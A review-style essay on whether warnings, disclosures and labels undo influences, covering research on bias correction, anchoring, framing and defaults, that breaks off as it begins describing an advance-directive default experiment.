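# Does Making People Aware of an Influence Neutralize It? Warnings, Disclosure and AI Labels

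## What a warning must do to undo an influence

People often try to protect one another from an influence by pointing it out. Newspapers mark paid articles as advertisements, broadcasters announce that a program contains product placement, doctors declare the money they take from drug makers, and some laws now require companies to tell customers when they are talking to a machine. An influence is anything that shifts a person's judgment, attitude, feeling or choice, whether or not the shift is justified. A disclosure is information about an influence's presence, source, purpose or workings. A forewarning is a disclosure that reaches people before they encounter the influence.

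These measures assume that an influence stops working once people notice it. Suppose a shopper always buys the cereal at eye level, and a friend explains why the shop put that brand there. She may start looking at the lower shelves, but she may also agree with everything her friend says and still buy the usual box.

### Five things to be aware of

Awareness of an influence can mean at least five different things.

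| What the person is aware of | In the shop | Where she might learn it |
|---|---|---|
| The stimulus | There is a box of cereal in front of her | Her own eyes |
| Its source | The manufacturer paid for that shelf | A "sponsored" or "made with AI" label |
| The purpose | The shop wants her to buy the dearer brand | A notice that this is an advertisement |
| The technique | Shoppers tend to take what is at eye level | A friend, a lesson, an article on marketing |
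| The effect on herself | She would otherwise have bought the cheaper box | Almost nowhere |

Most disclosures provide one or two of these. An identity label discloses only that AI made the content or that the speaker is an AI, so it provides the source. An intent disclosure provides the purpose by stating what a speaker or system is trying to make people think or do. No label can show people how an influence affected them. For the shopper, that depends on what she would have bought if the box had been on the bottom shelf, and she cannot observe that either.

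In a 1992 chapter cited in Wegener and Petty's *The Flexible Correction Model* (1997), the psychologist John Bargh drew a similar distinction between awareness of a stimulus and awareness of its influence. He argued that people who notice a stimulus can be as open to its influence as people who don't, as long as they don't realize it is affecting them.

### Four conditions for correction

Psychologists use the term "correction" for the attempt to remove an unwanted influence from one's own judgment. In 1994, Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke reviewed experiments on correction. They reported that awareness sometimes removed the influence, sometimes led people to adjust too little or too much, and sometimes changed nothing (quoted in Econlib, 2010).

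Wilson and Brekke argued that correcting a bias requires several conditions at once. Two years later, Wilson, Houston and colleagues (1996) restated these conditions in *A New Look at Anchoring Effects*. A person must be aware that a bias has occurred, want to correct it, know its direction and size, and have enough control over the response to adjust it, and any of these conditions can fail separately.

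People can fail to notice an influence, as Larry Jacoby and colleagues showed in their 1989 false-fame experiment. Participants read a list of names of people who weren't famous. Later they were more likely to judge those names famous, because the names felt familiar and they mistook the familiarity for fame. They made this mistake less often when the experimenters first asked them whether they recognized each name from the earlier list. *Sources of Mental Contamination* (2000) treats detecting an influence as a problem of remembering where a thought came from, and argues that an influence is harder to detect when it resembles the thing being judged.

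The wording of a warning also matters. *The smell of bias* reports three studies with 333 undergraduates in all. Some participants read that the context was biasing their judgment and that they should correct for it, but not what the bias was. Others read that they should correct if they felt there might be a bias. The first group always corrected, while the second did so only when the source of the bias was obvious. This result needs more caution than most because one coauthor, Diederik Stapel, was found years later to have invented data for dozens of other papers.

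People may fail to correct for an influence because they don't want to, as Richard Petty, Duane Wegener and Paul White found by accident. In the second experiment of *Flexible Correction Processes in Social Judgment* (1998), students at Ohio State University read a speech by a college official who had come from the University of Michigan, a rival school, and who either praised or insulted Ohio State students. Some readers were also told to keep their feelings about the speaker out of their judgment. Midway through data collection, Michigan's football team beat a previously undefeated Ohio State, and the researchers analyzed the later sessions separately. Students who came after the defeat reported making little effort to ignore the speaker (5.1 on an 11-point scale with the instruction and 4.8 without it), and the instruction made no difference to their opinions. The researchers suspect that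 when a dislike is strong and seems deserved, people may decline to correct for it even when asked.

**Knowing direction and size.** A person who knows that something has biased her still has to work out by how much. Wilson and colleagues argue this using anchoring, in which a number a person has just considered pulls a later estimate toward it. Someone who knows that a random number has affected her guess cannot tell how far to move the guess back. People who overestimate the bias correct too far and end up biased in the opposite direction.

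*Awareness of the influence as a determinant of assimilation versus contrast* (Strack, Schwarz and colleagues, 1993) reports such an overshoot in an experiment with 83 students. Each student listened to tones, marked them as high or low, and wrote down the word that came before each tone. For some students a few of the words meant "helpful", and for others they meant "dishonorable". After a number-searching task, everyone heard a story about Thomas, a research assistant who gets exam questions for a friend in danger of failing, an act both helpful and dishonest. Students who had written down the "helpful" words liked Thomas better (6.10 on a 9-point scale) than students who had written down the "dishonorable" ones (4.95). This is the usual effect of priming, in which a recently activated idea influences the next judgment.

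Before the story, half of the students had also answered four questions about the tone task, such as how well they remembered which adjectives went with a high tone. Nobody told them that the words might affect them. In this group the ratings reversed, with students who had friendly words giving Thomas 5.60 and those who had unfriendly words giving him 6.95. Most of the change came from the unfriendly words. Strack and colleagues suggest that people consider a favorable view of a stranger normal, so they suspect that a negative influence has moved them further than a positive one.

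Each condition had only about twenty students. This sort of priming has also replicated poorly since. In 2018, many laboratories repeated one of its classic experiments and found an effect close to zero. The numbers are much more useful as an illustration of overcorrection than as a measure of how common it is.

**Being able to adjust.** Strack and colleagues distinguish two ways to correct a judgment. A person can set the tainted information aside and judge again, or she can keep the judgment and shift her answer by the amount she thinks it is off. Judging again is safer, but it requires other information that the influence has not touched. To shift her answer, she must estimate the bias's direction and strength. Neither method helps much when the influence acts on something other than an answer. For example, a patient who takes an open-label placebo, an inert treatment that her doctor has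 told her is inert, cannot revise a change in her pain the way she could revise an estimate.

### Correcting for a bias that is not there

Wegener and Petty's flexible correction model closely resembles Wilson and Brekke's list. To correct for a bias, people must be motivated and able to look for biases, must find a possible one, must have or form a theory of its direction and size, and must be motivated and able to act on that theory. Wegener and Petty emphasize that people correct for the bias they think they have, and their theory of it may be wrong.

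Suppose a teacher marks an average essay straight after a brilliant one. If she thinks the brilliant essay has put her in a generous mood, she will lower the mark. If she thinks it has made the average essay look poor by comparison, she will raise it. If she has the direction wrong, her correction makes the error larger, and if the brilliant essay had no effect on her, the correction introduces a bias.

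Petty and colleagues tested this with the speech from the Michigan official, who argued that Ohio State should make students pass a comprehensive exam before graduating. The first experiment had 120 participants. Without any warning, students favored the proposal more when the speaker was likable (an average of 0.18 on a standardized scale) than when he was unpleasant (−0.35), though this difference was significant only at the 10% level. The researchers asked other students not to let factors such as their opinion of the speaker affect their ratings. These students favored the proposal slightly more when the speaker was unpleasant (0.23) than when he was likable (−0.07).

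Petty and colleagues also varied whether the speech contained strong or weak arguments. Strong arguments persuaded better, by the same amount whether or not students were asked to correct, so the students who corrected were not simply reading more carefully. Reading carefully would not have been enough to protect them. In an earlier experiment by Petty and other colleagues, a pleasant television program made people like an advertised product more, whether or not they had reason to think hard about the advertisement. In the careful viewers, the good mood affected their opinion of the product through their thoughts about it.

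The second experiment, with 56 students, separated the two kinds of effort further. Some students read that the exam would start the next year, which gave them reason to think hard about the speech. The others read that it was ten years away, and had to hold a seven-digit number in memory while they read. Without a warning, the less attentive readers were far more favorable when they liked the speaker (12.14 against 6.00), while his manner made almost no difference to the attentive ones (9.00 against 8.43). The request to judge the proposal on its merits changed both groups in a similar way. Because the attentive readers had hardly any bias to remove, the correction created one, and they found the unpleasant speaker more persuasive. With about seven students in each condition, the exact figures mean little, but their direction fits the model's prediction and the first experiment's results.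 This is a problem for blanket warnings, which also reach people the influence has not moved.

### Why people think it works on others

To correct for an influence, people must first recognize that their own judgment may be off. They find it much easier to think this about someone else's judgment. In 1983 the sociologist W. Phillips Davison coined the term "third-person effect" for the tendency to expect a persuasive message to sway other people more than oneself.

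A broader version is the bias blind spot. Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002) found in *The Bias Blind Spot* that people rated themselves as less prone to a range of biases than the average American, classmates in a seminar, and fellow travelers at an airport. In a follow-up study, participants read how the bias in question could have distorted their self-ratings. Those who had rated themselves as better than average still insisted that their ratings were accurate and objective. In another study, people thought a peer's explanation of a test result was self-serving but saw nothing self-serving in their own similar explanations.

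The self-other gap has held up in a replication. *The Bias Blind Spot*, in FORRT's archive of replications, records a 2021 study by Chandrashekar and colleagues in which people again rated themselves as less biased than others, by one standard deviation (d = −1.00). The archive lists the outcome as mixed because participants unexpectedly claimed fewer ordinary shortcomings than others too, though by only about a third of a standard deviation (d = −0.34).

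Pronin, Gilovich and Ross (2004), in *Objectivity in the Eye of the Beholder*, attribute the bias blind spot partly to vanity and partly to how judgment feels from the inside. People's own opinions seem to them to follow from the facts, so when others disagree, the disagreement looks like the others' bias. People also judge whether a colleague is biased by what he does, but judge whether they are biased themselves by looking inward for a sense of being pushed, which most influences don't produce.

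In these surveys, too many people rated themselves less biased than the average American for all of them to be right, though any one of them may be. Describing the bias to them was not enough to make them reconsider. A forewarning that explains a technique in general terms therefore tends to teach readers about other people's susceptibility but not their own.

### When noticing was enough

The best-known case in which awareness did undo an influence is the weather experiment that Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore published in 1983. Clore had worked on the idea that people come to like whoever is around when something good happens to them. Schwarz and Clore (2003) recall in *Mood as Information* that he wondered why, in that case, people do not all fall in love with the paymaster. One possible answer was that feelings with an unrelated cause sway a judgment only when people do not know their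 source. Research on physical arousal had already suggested this.

Their first experiment put 61 undergraduates in a small, dark, soundproof room. They told some that earlier participants had felt tense and depressed there, told others that the room made people elated, and told a control group nothing about it. The students then described a happy or a sad event from their lives in detail, which put them in the matching mood, and said how satisfied they were with life as a whole. Sad students who could blame the room for their mood gave it less weight when they judged their lives.

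The second experiment in *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being* had 84 participants, according to the paper's abstract. An interviewer pretending to call from out of town telephoned students on the first sunny days of spring or on rainy days soon afterwards. One group just answered questions about life satisfaction. The interviewer first asked a second group, "By the way, how's the weather down there?" and told a third that the researchers were interested in how the weather affects mood. Students who had heard nothing about the weather reported more satisfaction with their lives on sunny days than on rainy ones. In the other two groups this difference disappeared, again because students in the worse mood, here those called on rainy days, reported more satisfaction.

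According to Schwarz and Clore, people judge their lives partly by how they feel about them, and they mistake their current mood for part of that feeling. The mistake is easy to make because a mood, unlike anger, is not about anything in particular. Once people think of the rain as a cause of their mood, they can stop treating the mood as evidence about their lives and judge by everything else they know. In Strack's terms, they can start again from clean information, without having to guess how much the rain lowered their rating. This largely explains why a casual question about the weather was enough here. Someone guessing a quantity they know nothing about has much less other information to use.

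The weather effect has not held up well in large datasets. Simonsohn (2015), in *Rain & Happiness*, notes that the original gap between sunny and rainy days was about 1.7 points on a ten-point scale, larger than the roughly 1.5-point gap between people who married in the past year and people who lost a spouse. On Simonsohn's reading, an Australian survey with 90,000 observations found basically no effect, though the economists who analyzed it described a robust one. A study of a million Americans found none either, even on days that were unusually sunny for the season. Dolan (2025), in *Can sunshine make you happier?*, reports that people in a large Chinese dataset were slightly more satisfied on sunnier days.

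Simonsohn does not think the large surveys refute the theory that people use their moods as information, and Schwarz has objected that the surveys never measured mood. They also did not vary people's attention to the weather, but they do cast doubt on how large an influence the telephone question removed. The original experiment could not have measured this well, because it had only 84 people across two kinds of weather and three kinds of question, or around fourteen per group. It is better evidence of how correction can work than of how much difference a remark about the weather makes.

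### What it takes to call an influence neutralized

To compare results from such different experiments one needs a common measure. The remaining share is the effect of an influence on warned people divided by its effect on unwarned people:

remaining share = (warned group − control group) ÷ (unwarned group − control group)

Suppose a newspaper article on a new tax moves unwarned readers 10 points on a 100-point scale of support, compared with a control group that never read it. Readers who knew beforehand that a lobby group had written the article move 4 points. The remaining share of the influence is 4 ÷ 10, or 0.4. A share of 0 means the warning neutralized the influence, 1 means it had no effect, and anything above 1 means it increased the influence.

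When a study compares two opposite influences instead of using a control group, dividing the gap between them after a warning by the gap without one gives the share of the influence that remains. The share is negative if people overcorrect. For the likable and unpleasant speakers in Petty's first experiment, it is −0.30 ÷ 0.53, or about −0.6. In the experiment with Thomas, it is about −1.2 for how much students liked him and almost exactly 0 for the tone of their own descriptions of him. The share is meaningless when the gap without a warning is close to zero, as it was for Petty's attentive readers, because there was no influence for a warning to reduce.

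A common mistake is to treat "no significant difference" as "no difference". If the article on the tax had 89 readers in each group and individual answers varied with a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error of a difference between two groups would be about 3 points. The warned group's 4-point effect would not be statistically significant, and a careless writer would report that the disclosure had eliminated the influence. But the 95% confidence interval would run from about −2 to 10 points, so the data would be compatible with none of the influence remaining or with nearly all of it remaining. The fall from 10 points to 4 would be just as uncertain, since the true reduction could be anywhere from almost nothing to 12 points.

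To show that an influence has gone, researchers need an equivalence test. They decide in advance on the largest effect they would ignore, say 2 points either way, and then test whether the data rule out anything bigger. Usually this means checking whether a 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −2 and 2. In the example it runs from about −1 to 9, so the test fails. If there were 3,200 readers in each group and the warned ones moved half a point, the interval would run from about −0.3 to 1.3, and the researchers could fairly call the remaining influence negligible. Most experiments on warnings are far smaller, and the ones by Petty, Strack and Schwarz could not have passed such a test with any sensible margin.

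It also matters what the researchers ask, because a person can think less of a source and be moved by it just as much. Once the label tells readers that the tax article comes from a lobby group, they may rate the group as untrustworthy and still adopt the opinion it wanted them to have. Ratings of trust, bias or credibility measure how people perceive a source, whereas the remaining share concerns the opinion, estimate or choice that the source was trying to change.

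Petty's two experiments show that people can try to ignore a feeling and still be influenced by it, and that they can correct for a feeling without changing it. In the second experiment, even students who had received no instruction said they had tried to ignore their feelings about the speaker, averaging 6.9 on the 11-point scale, yet the less attentive among them gave his proposal twice as much support when they liked him. In the first, asking students to correct for their feelings eliminated the speaker's advantage but did not change how likable they found him.

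## Anchoring after a warning

Anchoring is convenient for testing warnings. Researchers can pick the anchor number at random, so nobody has a good reason to use it, and they can measure how far it moves people's estimates.

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the best-known demonstration of anchoring in 1974. They spun a wheel of fortune, asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then asked for their best estimate. People typically guessed 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65, according to Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, in *Anchoring effect*. A common measure of anchoring divides the gap between the estimates by the gap between the anchors, which here gives 20 ÷ 55, or 0.36. A score of 0 would mean the wheel had no effect, and 1 would mean the estimates differed by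 as much as the anchors.

Experience offers little protection against anchoring. Mussweiler and colleagues also describe an experiment in which trial judges, who averaged more than 15 years on the job, chose a sentence after considering a demand from a computer science student playing the prosecutor. For the same crime, judges who considered a demand of 34 months gave sentences almost 8 months longer than those who considered 12 months.

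### Two explanations, two predictions

Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start from the anchor and adjust, but stop too soon. Simmons, LeBoeuf and Nelson (2010) lay out the steps in *The Effect of Accuracy Motivation on Anchoring and Adjustment*. Suppose someone is asked whether the Mississippi, which is about 2,300 miles long, is longer or shorter than 1,200 miles. She decides it is longer and tries a higher figure, say 1,500. If that seems reasonable she stops, and if it doesn't she goes higher. Because she has only a vague idea of the length, a wide range of figures seems reasonable to her, and she stops near the end of that range closest to the anchor. If anchoring works this way, a warning should help, because someone who knows that people stop too early can keep adjusting.

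In 1997 Fritz Strack and Thomas Mussweiler proposed a different explanation, selective accessibility. To say whether the African share is above or below 65%, people first consider whether it might be 65%, which brings to mind facts that fit a high figure. When they then make their own estimate, those facts are the easiest to recall. One piece of evidence, described in *Overlap of accessible information undermines the anchoring effect*, is that people were quicker to recognize words associated with luxury cars after comparing the average price of a car with a high anchor.

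On this account a warning should do very little. The person is drawing on what she knows about Africa, and she can't tell which facts came to mind only because of the wheel. If she thinks harder, she goes over the same lopsided set of facts. To help her, someone would have to prompt her to recall facts that point the other way.

### Warning students about the number

In the last experiment of their 1996 paper, Wilson and colleagues asked 408 psychology students how many physicians the local Yellow Pages listed. All of them had said they knew little about the subject. Before answering, everyone except a control group copied down a high ID number and said whether the number of physicians was greater or smaller than the ID number.

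Seven groups also read a warning that a number in a person's head can influence her later answers. It gave an example and told the students to be careful not to let this happen. The researchers varied the rest of its content and its timing. Some students were not told the direction of the influence, some were correctly told that high numbers push answers up, and one group was wrongly told that they push answers down.

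| What the students read | When they read it | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| No ID number and no warning | – | 219 |
| ID number, but no warning yet | – | 745 |
| High numbers raise people's answers | Before the ID number | 487 |
| The same, and that their ID number might do this | Before the ID number | 539 |
| The same, and that their ID number might do this | After copying the ID number | 501 |
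| High numbers lower people's answers (false) | Before the ID number | 641 |

Every group with an ID number guessed significantly higher than the control group, and these groups did not differ significantly from one another, whether or not they had been warned. Wilson and colleagues concluded that the warnings did not undo the anchor's effect. Mussweiler, Englich and Strack go further, writing that even warning people of the direction of the distortion does not reduce it.

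The data do not support this stronger claim, and they fit a partial reduction better than no reduction at all. The students who guessed 745 on average read the warning only afterwards, and they lowered their guesses significantly when they had a chance to revise them. Students who read a true warning before comparing the ID number with the number of physicians also guessed lower, as a group, than students who read the false one. With 745 as the unwarned estimate, the remaining share for the true warnings in the table is between 0.5 and 0.6. That figure is rough, because the 745 comes from only 45 students and a few very high guesses can shift the average a lot.

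Afterwards the students rated how much the ID number had influenced them and other people, on a scale where 5 meant no effect. The average was 5.23 for themselves and 5.53 for others. The warnings changed how students rated others but not how they rated themselves. The two groups that read the warning latest rated the influence on others at about 6. Students who said the number had no effect on them still guessed 365 on average, compared with 219 in the control group.

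Wilson and colleagues' students adjusted too little, while students in Strack's experiment who were reminded of a priming task adjusted too much. Wilson and colleagues think this is because some influences are easier to believe in than others. People can easily believe that an unkind word might affect their impression of a stranger. They find it much harder to believe that an ID number could change their estimate of how many doctors are in town, so they see little to correct.

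### Anchors that people think of themselves

People sometimes generate their own anchors. Someone wondering when vodka freezes may start from 0°C, because she knows that water freezes there, and adjust downward because she knows that alcohol freezes at a lower temperature. Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich argued that people adjust from self-generated anchors, while anchors that someone else supplies work through selective recall. If so, warnings and rewards should reduce only the effect of self-generated anchors, and *When Effortful Thinking Influences Judgmental Anchoring* (2005) reports two experiments with that result.

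The second of these tested a warning on 48 people at a large Boston-area train station. They answered six questions like the one about vodka and six that supplied an anchor, for example by asking whether the telephone was invented before or after 1920 and then in what year. People who had read a warning moved further from their own anchors than people who had not, but no further from the supplied ones.

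In *Forewarning Does Not Increase Adjustment From Self-Generated Anchors*, Smith and Norris repeated the experiment three times, with 207 students online, 195 students in a laboratory and 197 local residents. Their warning described a real estate agent who thinks first of the last house she assessed and so misjudges the next one. It asked participants not to anchor too much on the first information that came to mind, and to adjust their estimates. For self-generated anchors, the warning slightly increased adjustment in one sample, decreased it in another and made no difference in the third. They found no overall effect across the three samples, which together had twelve times as many people as the original experiment. The warning made no difference to supplied anchors either, which matches the 2005 result.

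Other teams have reached the same conclusion. In *Need for Cognition, Cognitive Load, and Forewarning do not Moderate Anchoring Effects* (2024), Röseler, Bögler and colleagues ran three more replications with 657 people in total and found no evidence that a warning changed either kind of anchoring. FORRT's *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic* also lists a 2021 replication by Kroworsch and colleagues, who reported evidence that warnings do not help with self-generated anchors, a stronger result than failing to find an effect.

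Smith and Norris warned participants that anchoring could make their estimates too high or too low. Wilson's true warnings gave the direction of the error, which may be why his students adjusted their guesses a little.

### Why trying harder often fails

If people stay close to anchors out of laziness, a reward for accuracy should move them away. Wilson and colleagues tested this in an earlier experiment with 58 students, offering dinner for two to the student with the most accurate answer. Half competed on the question about physicians, and the other half on a question about how many varieties of rice there are. The anchor raised guesses about physicians just as much in both groups. Students competing on the physicians question thought the anchor had affected them less than it affected other people, while the other group thought it had affected them more.

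Simmons and colleagues think rewards for accuracy fail to reduce anchoring because people don't know whether to adjust up or down. In their example, someone who knows nothing about buffalo might guess that one has 520,000 hairs after seeing an anchor of 500,000. Offering her money for accuracy gives her no reason to go higher, because she may already have gone too far or in the wrong direction. In one of their experiments, students estimated the distance from Detroit to Phoenix after seeing an anchor of 1,200 miles. Only 27% thought they had moved too little from the anchor. When the researchers said whether the answer was above or below 1,200 miles, the share rose to 51%.

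In a second experiment, 249 students answered ten such questions. The researchers offered some of them $100 for the best set of estimates, and told some of them whether each answer was above or below the anchor. The money reduced anchoring on all ten questions among students who knew the direction. It made no difference to the others. In a third experiment, students could revise their estimates for a chance at a gift certificate. They moved further from absurd anchors, such as 2005 for the year the sitcom *Seinfeld* first aired, but if anything moved slightly back toward plausible ones, such as 1995. (The answer is 1989.)

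This suggests that a person can adjust if she knows which direction to move, but telling her the direction isn't a very practical warning. Telling someone that the true distance is more than 1,200 miles gives her part of the answer, and the person giving the warning often doesn't know the answer either. A friend can tell a house buyer that asking prices work as anchors without knowing whether this house is worth more or less than the asking price.

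### Giving people something to do

Another approach is to change how people think about the question without explaining the influence. In *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (2000), Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer asked experts in a real-world setting to "consider the opposite" by listing arguments against an anchor before giving an estimate. This made the experts less anchored. In a second experiment, the effects of the anchor and the exercise were additive, so the exercise seems to offset the anchor's influence without stopping it. Gretchen Chapman and Eric Johnson had similarly argued in 1999 that an anchor makes people think of what it has in common with the thing they are judging and overlook the differences, so prompting people to look for differences should weaken its effect. *Magic of Figures*, a working paper that reviews this research, reports that telling people about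 anchoring or paying them for accuracy usually fails to protect them, while arguments against the anchor can reduce the effect.

Someone who lists reasons why a price is too high makes her judgment again, as the people in the weather experiment did, so she doesn't have to work out how much the price has influenced her. This works less well for someone who knows almost nothing about the subject, because she will have few reasons to list. It also takes more effort than reading a label, and a person has to suspect a particular number before she can argue against it.

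Debiasing training combines explanation with practice. In 2015, Carey Morewedge and colleagues tested single training sessions on several biases, including anchoring. People either watched a video or played a computer game that gave them practice and feedback on their own answers. Players' bias scores fell by about a third immediately afterwards and were still about a quarter lower at least two months later. The video reduced bias by a little under a fifth. These figures combine anchoring with other biases, so they don't show how much anchoring alone fell.

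The game may have been more effective because of its feedback. If the designers know the right answers, a game can show a player that her own judgment was wrong, which Wilson's written warnings could not do.

### Does anchoring itself replicate?

Anchoring is among the most reliable effects in psychology when people compare a number they have been given with the quantity they are about to estimate. The Many Labs project, in which teams around the world repeated 13 well-known experiments with thousands of people, found this effect clearly in 2014. Some other well-known anchoring findings have failed to replicate, so whether there is any influence for a warning to remove depends on what people do with the number.

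Anchoring even affects estimates of what people have just done. In *What have I just done?* (Cheek, Coe-Odess and Schwartz, 2015), students walked up 23 stairs and then estimated how many they had climbed. Students given no anchor guessed 23.2 on average. Those first asked whether the number was more or less than 35 guessed 28.0, and those asked about 11 guessed 19.9. In another experiment, people had just solved 22 arithmetic problems, and the anchors were a negative number and 172. Neither was a plausible hint, but the high anchor still produced higher estimates than the low one (24.1 against 19.7).

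There is much weaker evidence that numbers act as anchors when they are merely present nearby. In 2008 Clayton Critcher and Gilovich reported that people's estimates shifted with incidental numbers, such as one in a product's name, but a far larger replication of one of their experiments found no effect. Reported anchoring by numbers flashed too quickly to notice has also failed to replicate. Wilson's group found that copying five pages of numbers raised students' estimates of how many fellow students would get cancer, but the increase was fairly small, and copying one page had no effect.

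The evidence that anchors affect prices is mixed. In 2003 Dan Ariely and colleagues asked 55 business students whether they would pay the last two digits of their social security number, in dollars, for goods such as wine and a keyboard. Students with higher digits were willing to pay more. A Swedish team found a similar effect, but two other teams, which rolled dice in front of people and asked them for selling prices, found none.

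The evidence for anchoring is stronger than the evidence for the theories that explain it. If people adjust their estimates step by step away from the anchor, they should stay closer to it when they have less time. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, tested this in four preregistered studies with 898 people and found no effect of time. Anchoring was strong when people typed in their estimates, but largely disappeared in two studies that used a visual scale or a choice between two options. They also consider the selective accessibility model falsified, because others could not reproduce its key results. This weakens the original reason for expecting "considering the opposite" to work, and the experiments supporting that technique date from before preregistration was common. General warnings have worked poorly in several samples, and that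 finding does not depend on either theory.

The warning experiments all used anchors that people either compared with the answer or used as a starting point, and these anchors have a strong influence. Most numbers that merely appear nearby probably have no effect, so warning people about all of them would encourage needless corrections like those Petty's attentive readers made.

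## Frames and defaults whose purpose is disclosed

A framing effect occurs when describing the same options in different words changes what people choose. A default is the option that takes effect if a person does nothing. Researchers often cite evidence about one to support claims about the other because both depend on how a choice is presented. But a frame changes only the words, while a default also determines what happens to people who don't respond. Researchers have also tested disclosure far more often on defaults than on frames.

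### One choice, two descriptions

The standard example of a framing effect comes from *The framing of decisions and the psychology of choice* (1981). Tversky and Kahneman asked people to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programs to fight it. One group read the programs' outcomes described as lives saved, and another read them described as deaths.

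| Description | Certain program | Risky program |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 people will be saved | One-third chance that all 600 will be saved, two-thirds chance that nobody will be |
| Deaths | 400 people will die | One-third chance that nobody will die, two-thirds chance that all 600 will |

Both rows describe the same outcomes, since saving 200 of 600 people means 400 die. Yet 72% of the people who read about lives saved chose the certain program, compared with 22% of those who read about deaths.

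The usual explanation is prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky had published two years earlier. On this theory, the wording suggests a starting point, and people see outcomes as gains or losses from it. Each further life gained or lost counts for less than the one before. Suppose the weight people give to lives gained or lost grew with the square root of their number. Saving 200 people for certain would be worth about 14 and a one-third chance of saving 600 only about 8, so the certain program would look better. When the outcomes are described as deaths, a certain loss of 400 would feel like −20 and a two-thirds chance of losing 600 like −16, so the gamble would look better.

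Kühberger (2023), in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, reports that the risky-choice framing effect has appeared in hundreds of studies, and that changing the details of the problem alters its size without removing it. Other kinds of framing have less dependable effects. People judge ground beef differently when the seller calls it 80% lean instead of 20% fat, but this effect shrinks or disappears once they can try the product. Messages that stress the benefits of acting have almost the same effect as messages that stress the costs of not acting, so a warning about that kind of framing would have little influence to remove.

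### Thinking harder about one description

If framing effects came from carelessness, people who thought harder would show smaller ones. LeBoeuf and Shafir (2003), in *Deep Thoughts and Shallow Frames*, tested this with 365 Princeton students and seven framing problems, including the disease problem. Each student saw only one version of a problem. About half had to explain their choices in writing, and all filled in a questionnaire about how much they enjoy thinking.

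All seven problems produced framing effects. In the disease problem, 28% of students chose the risky program when they read about lives saved, and 68% did when they read about deaths. Students who enjoyed thinking were as susceptible as the others, and having to give reasons didn't reduce the effect. Of 28 tests of whether thought changed the framing effect, only one was statistically significant, and it showed an increase rather than a reduction. In that test, on a choice between surgery and radiation for cancer, the frame affected only the students who had to explain their choice.

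Some earlier experiments had found that thinking about a problem reduces the framing effect. In one, by Winston Sieck and Frank Yates, the effect shrank only after people had spent 50 minutes on the problem, and a gap of 18 percentage points remained. LeBoeuf and Shafir also cite studies in which experts were as susceptible as novices, and in which paying people made no difference.

When a student reads only about lives saved, nothing prompts her to think about deaths instead, and thinking harder about the description she has doesn't give her the other one.

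### Seeing both descriptions

Showing people both versions of a framed problem gives them more than a general warning would, because they can see how the framing affects their own answers. In their second study, LeBoeuf and Shafir gave 292 students both versions of the disease problem about 50 minutes apart, with other tasks in between and the programs renamed. Most students (72%) chose the same program twice, and three-quarters of those who switched did so in the direction that framing predicts.

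The frame therefore moved the students' choices by about 14 percentage points overall, compared with a gap of 32 points between the students who began with deaths and those who began with lives saved. That gives a remaining share of about 0.4, but this figure overstates the protection because many students who answered consistently were repeating the answer the first version had led them to give. Students who enjoyed thinking were more consistent than the others (79% against 65%), but the first version had influenced them just as much.

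LeBoeuf and Shafir compare this to the Necker cube, a line drawing that people can see in either of two orientations but never in both at once. Even someone who knows both descriptions of the disease feels inclined toward one choice when she reads the first and toward the other when she reads the second. Students in the weather experiment could set their mood aside and judge again, but she has no neutral description to start from.

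Frisch (1989), in *True and Pseudo Framing Effects*, gave 31 students both versions of nine problems in a single session, then showed them each pair together and asked whether the difference in description should matter. On the disease problem, 65% had answered the two versions differently, but only 10% thought the versions deserved different answers. Frisch calls this a true framing effect because people who show it have made a mistake by their own standards. The 65% is much higher than the 28% of LeBoeuf and Shafir's students who switched programs, partly because Frisch's students rated their preference from 1 to 10 and any change of rating counted as a different answer.

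Other problems gave the opposite result. Frisch asked students how often they would play tennis with a painful elbow, and 77% expected to play more if they had paid $300 to join a club. Economists would call this an error, since the money is gone whether or not they play, but 80% of the students said that having paid should make a difference. Warning them about this "bias" would mean asking them to correct something they endorse. With 31 students the percentages are rough, but the experiment shows that a framing effect isn't necessarily a mistake.

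Researchers who show people both versions of a problem usually hide the connection with a delay or unrelated questions, assuming that anyone who notices it will correct their answers. Aczel, Szollosi and Bago (2018) tested that assumption in three experiments in *The Effect of Transparency on Framing Effects in Within-subjects Designs*. Framing effects appeared even when the connection was not hidden, and the researchers found no convincing evidence that hiding it was worthwhile. They suggest that people may not regard the two versions as the same problem. Frisch's students did regard the two versions of the disease problem as the same, but only after she showed them side by side and asked.

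### Warnings about framing

Few experiments have given people a plain warning about framing. In 2010 Fei-Fei Cheng and Chin-Shan Wu reported that warnings could reduce the framing effect in online shoppers, depending on how strong the warnings were and how much the shoppers cared about the purchase. One experiment on product descriptions can't show that warnings would also work on the disease problem.

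There is also some evidence that making people consider both sides reduces framing effects. In *Framing effect debiasing in medical decision making*, Almashat and colleagues (2008) asked students to list the advantages and disadvantages of each treatment in three medical stories before choosing, and the framing effect disappeared. The study had only 102 students, too few to rule out a small remaining effect. LeBoeuf and Shafir's students had to justify a choice but not list points for both sides, and they did not get this benefit. Another option is to give patients both the survival rate and the death rate, which LeBoeuf and Shafir say has had some success.

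### Bovens's claim about defaults

Defaults are the best-known example of a nudge, Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's term for a change in how a choice is presented that steers people without forbidding any option or changing its price much. For example, employees are far more likely to save for a pension if their employer enrolls them automatically and lets them opt out.

In 2009 the philosopher Luc Bovens argued that nudges "typically work best in the dark". Students who learn that a cafeteria has rearranged its food to improve their diet may not eat any better, and employees who learn why a savings plan appeals to them may be less inclined to join. Bovens also thought that people should be able to discover a nudge if they looked for it, so on his view making a nudge ethical may weaken it. In 2011 a House of Lords committee said it preferred that governments disclose their nudges directly,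 but accepted that it was enough if a perceptive person could spot them, partly because full disclosure might make them less effective.

### Disclosing a default for end-of-life care

Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues tested Bovens's claim on a serious but hypothetical choice in *Warning* (2015). They asked Carnegie Mellon alumni and *New York Times* readers, with an average age of about 50, to fill in an advance directive, a form that tells doctors what treatment a person wants if they become too ill to say. It covered resuscitation, dialysis, feeding tubes, intensive care and ventilators.

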